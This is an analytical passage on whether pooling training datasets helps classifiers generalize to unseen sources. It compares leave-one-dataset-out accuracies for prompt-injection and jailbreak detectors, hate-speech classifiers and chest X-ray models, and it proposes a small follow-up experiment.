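Training a classifier on one source doesn't always prepare it for another source on the same subject. Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained BERTweet, a language model built from tweets, on the sexism dataset "Call me sexist, but". It scored 87 on unseen tweets from that dataset but only 52 on another sexism dataset. The two datasets differ in how their creators found and labelled the tweets.

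### When removing data helps

Among the indirect injection datasets, accuracy rose on some and fell on others, which the average doesn't show. Accuracy on LLMail was 9.9 points higher when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also removed from the training pool than when only LLMail was removed. All three consist mainly of attacks hidden in other text, so training on two similar datasets had made the classifier worse at catching attacks in emails.

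Since the average for the category still fell by 0.7 points, the other two datasets must have lost ground. If the average weights datasets by size, they lost about seven points between them. (The starting figure of 62.3% is itself a little odd. Fomin's separate LODO results for the three datasets give a weighted average of 67.7%, so the category test may have used slightly different settings.)

Fomin attributes the gain on LLMail to removing a confounding signal, which is plausible but untested. Every LLMail prompt is an attack, so a classifier that simply flagged more emails would also score higher. Checking this would require the same classifier's false-alarm rate on ordinary emails, which he doesn't report.

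The weak spots also move when the pool stays almost the same and only the language model changes. These are Fomin's LODO accuracies for two sizes of Llama, each using the final layer:

| Left-out dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 42.8% | 51.7% |
| yanismiraoui (jailbreaks in several languages) | 55.8% | 77.5% |
| Mosscap | 79.4% | 94.6% |
| BIPIA | 63.1% | 42.1% |
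| InjecAgent | 98.9% | 64.8% |
| Average, weighted by size | 81.8% | 82.5% |

The average rose by less than a point, while accuracy on yanismiraoui rose by 22 points and accuracy on InjecAgent fell by 34. (For the larger model, Fomin used only 299 of the LLMail prompts to save computing time, which affects the average slightly.)

### Hate-speech data at equal size

Antypas and Camacho-Collados are among the few who compared a pool of text datasets with a single source of the same size. Their size-matched pools beat the best single source on average, and they conclude that combining datasets helps even without more data.

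As noted earlier, much of the pool's lead comes from one of the twelve test sets, the tweets about East Asians. Leaving it out and averaging the other eleven gives these macro-F1 scores, calculated from the published ones:

| Language model | Best single source | Pool cut to the same size | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 62.4 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| TimeLMs | 65.7 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| RoBERTa | 63.9 | 63.6 | 70.0 |
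| BERT | 60.6 | 62.5 | 69.6 |

The advantage of variety disappears for TimeLMs and RoBERTa and shrinks to about two points for BERT. Only BERTweet keeps a large advantage. The full pool is still clearly better for all four models, so for all but BERTweet, most of the gain came from volume. BERTweet may differ because its best single source has 5,291 tweets, while those of the other three have between 1,147 and 2,099, and a larger sample can include a useful number of tweets from each dataset.

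Dismissing the East Asian test set as an outlier would be wrong, though, because it covers a kind of prejudice that the best single sources barely contain, and filling such gaps is one of the main reasons for pooling. Variety seems to have helped a great deal where the single source had a gap and much less elsewhere.

All twelve test sets come from sources that also supplied training data, so the table can't show how well a classifier performs on a source left out of the pool. The only outside test is the set of 171 tweets that Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected separately, and its mixed results, described earlier, don't support a firm conclusion.

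### Adding a hospital

Adding a source can reduce accuracy even when the test includes that source. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *When More is Less*, using chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. They trained networks to detect a disease using images from one hospital, then trained them again with images from another hospital added, and tested both versions on unseen images from the two hospitals. Twelve ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels gave 108 comparisons.

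They divided the test images into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and reported the lowest accuracy among the groups. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this accuracy in 43% of the comparisons. When they cut the combined data to the size of the original hospital's data, the share of comparisons in which it fell rose to 51%. Some of the benefit of adding the second hospital therefore came from having more images.

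Their explanation is the same shortcut that affects pooled safety datasets. An enlarged heart appears in 17% of the images from one hospital and 2.5% of those from another. A network trained on both can improve its score by recognising the hospital and adjusting its guess. Recognising the hospital is very easy. A network given only an 8 by 8 pixel patch from the centre of an image identified the right hospital out of four 73% of the time.

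If networks use this shortcut, accuracy should rise for the groups where the shortcut gives the right answer and fall for the others. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 comparisons where adding a hospital had done harm.

A simpler explanation for some of the damage may be that adding a hospital with little disease can make a network predict disease less often everywhere. This lowers accuracy on sick patients even if the network ranks the images as well as before. The median worst-group accuracy was only 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for an enlarged heart, so most networks misclassified most of the images in their worst group. The harm was greater when the added hospital had less disease, which fits both explanations.

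Compton and colleagues then removed healthy images from the hospital with less disease until both had the same share of diseased images. This improved the result in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had done harm, and in 33 of those 45 the balanced pair also beat the single hospital. But balancing worsened the result in 26 of the 61 comparisons where the second hospital had helped, probably because it threw images away.

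Safety pools are harder to balance than the hospital pairs. Both hospitals in every pair had sick and healthy patients, so the ratio of sick to healthy could be balanced, which isn't possible for a source with only one label.

### Which studies measure the pooling gain

These results are easy to set against each other as though they answered one question. They actually compare different things:

| Study | Test source left out of the pool? | Comparison with a single source? | Control for size? | What it measures |
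|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pooling gain |
| Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 171 outside tweets | Yes | Yes | Yes | A rough pooling gain |
| Antypas and Camacho-Collados, twelve test sets | No | Yes | Yes | The benefit of pooling inside the pool |
| Compton and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | The effect of an added source on a test that includes it |
| Fomin | Yes | No | No | Remaining gap |
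| Mo and colleagues, Majhi and colleagues | Yes | No | No | A rough remaining gap |
| Ghosh and colleagues, WildGuard and AegisGuard | Yes | No | No | Home advantage of each pool |

The gain on the outside tweets is a rough estimate, partly because Antypas and Camacho-Collados chose the single source by its average on the twelve other test sets. Another source might have done better on those tweets, which would make the gain smaller.

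All the results in the table on guard models and on attacks against language models concern the remaining gap or something like it. They show fairly consistently that the gaps are often large, differ greatly between datasets, and grow when sources closely related to the one left out are also removed from the pool. A large gap doesn't prove that pooling achieved nothing, because a classifier trained on the best single source might have done much worse.

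There is less evidence on the gain from pooling, and it is less encouraging. The only study that measured this gain for every left-out source used three sets of photographs, and it found that pooling did worse than training on the best single source. The only test on text included 20 hateful tweets.

Keeping either AdvBench or HarmBench in the pool improves results when testing on the other, which is also indirect evidence that pooling can help a great deal. Pooling almost certainly helps when the pool includes a dataset closely related to the one being tested. It is less clear whether pooling helps when the pool has no related dataset, and nothing here shows a reliable gain in that case.

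It has therefore not been shown for safety classifiers that pooling only moves the failure, or that it reduces the failure on truly new sources. A small experiment could help test both claims. Using the six datasets in Fomin's collection that contain both labels, a researcher could train one classifier on each dataset, one on each pool of five, one on a size-matched sample of each pool of five, and one on all six. This requires 19 logistic regressions, which take minutes each.
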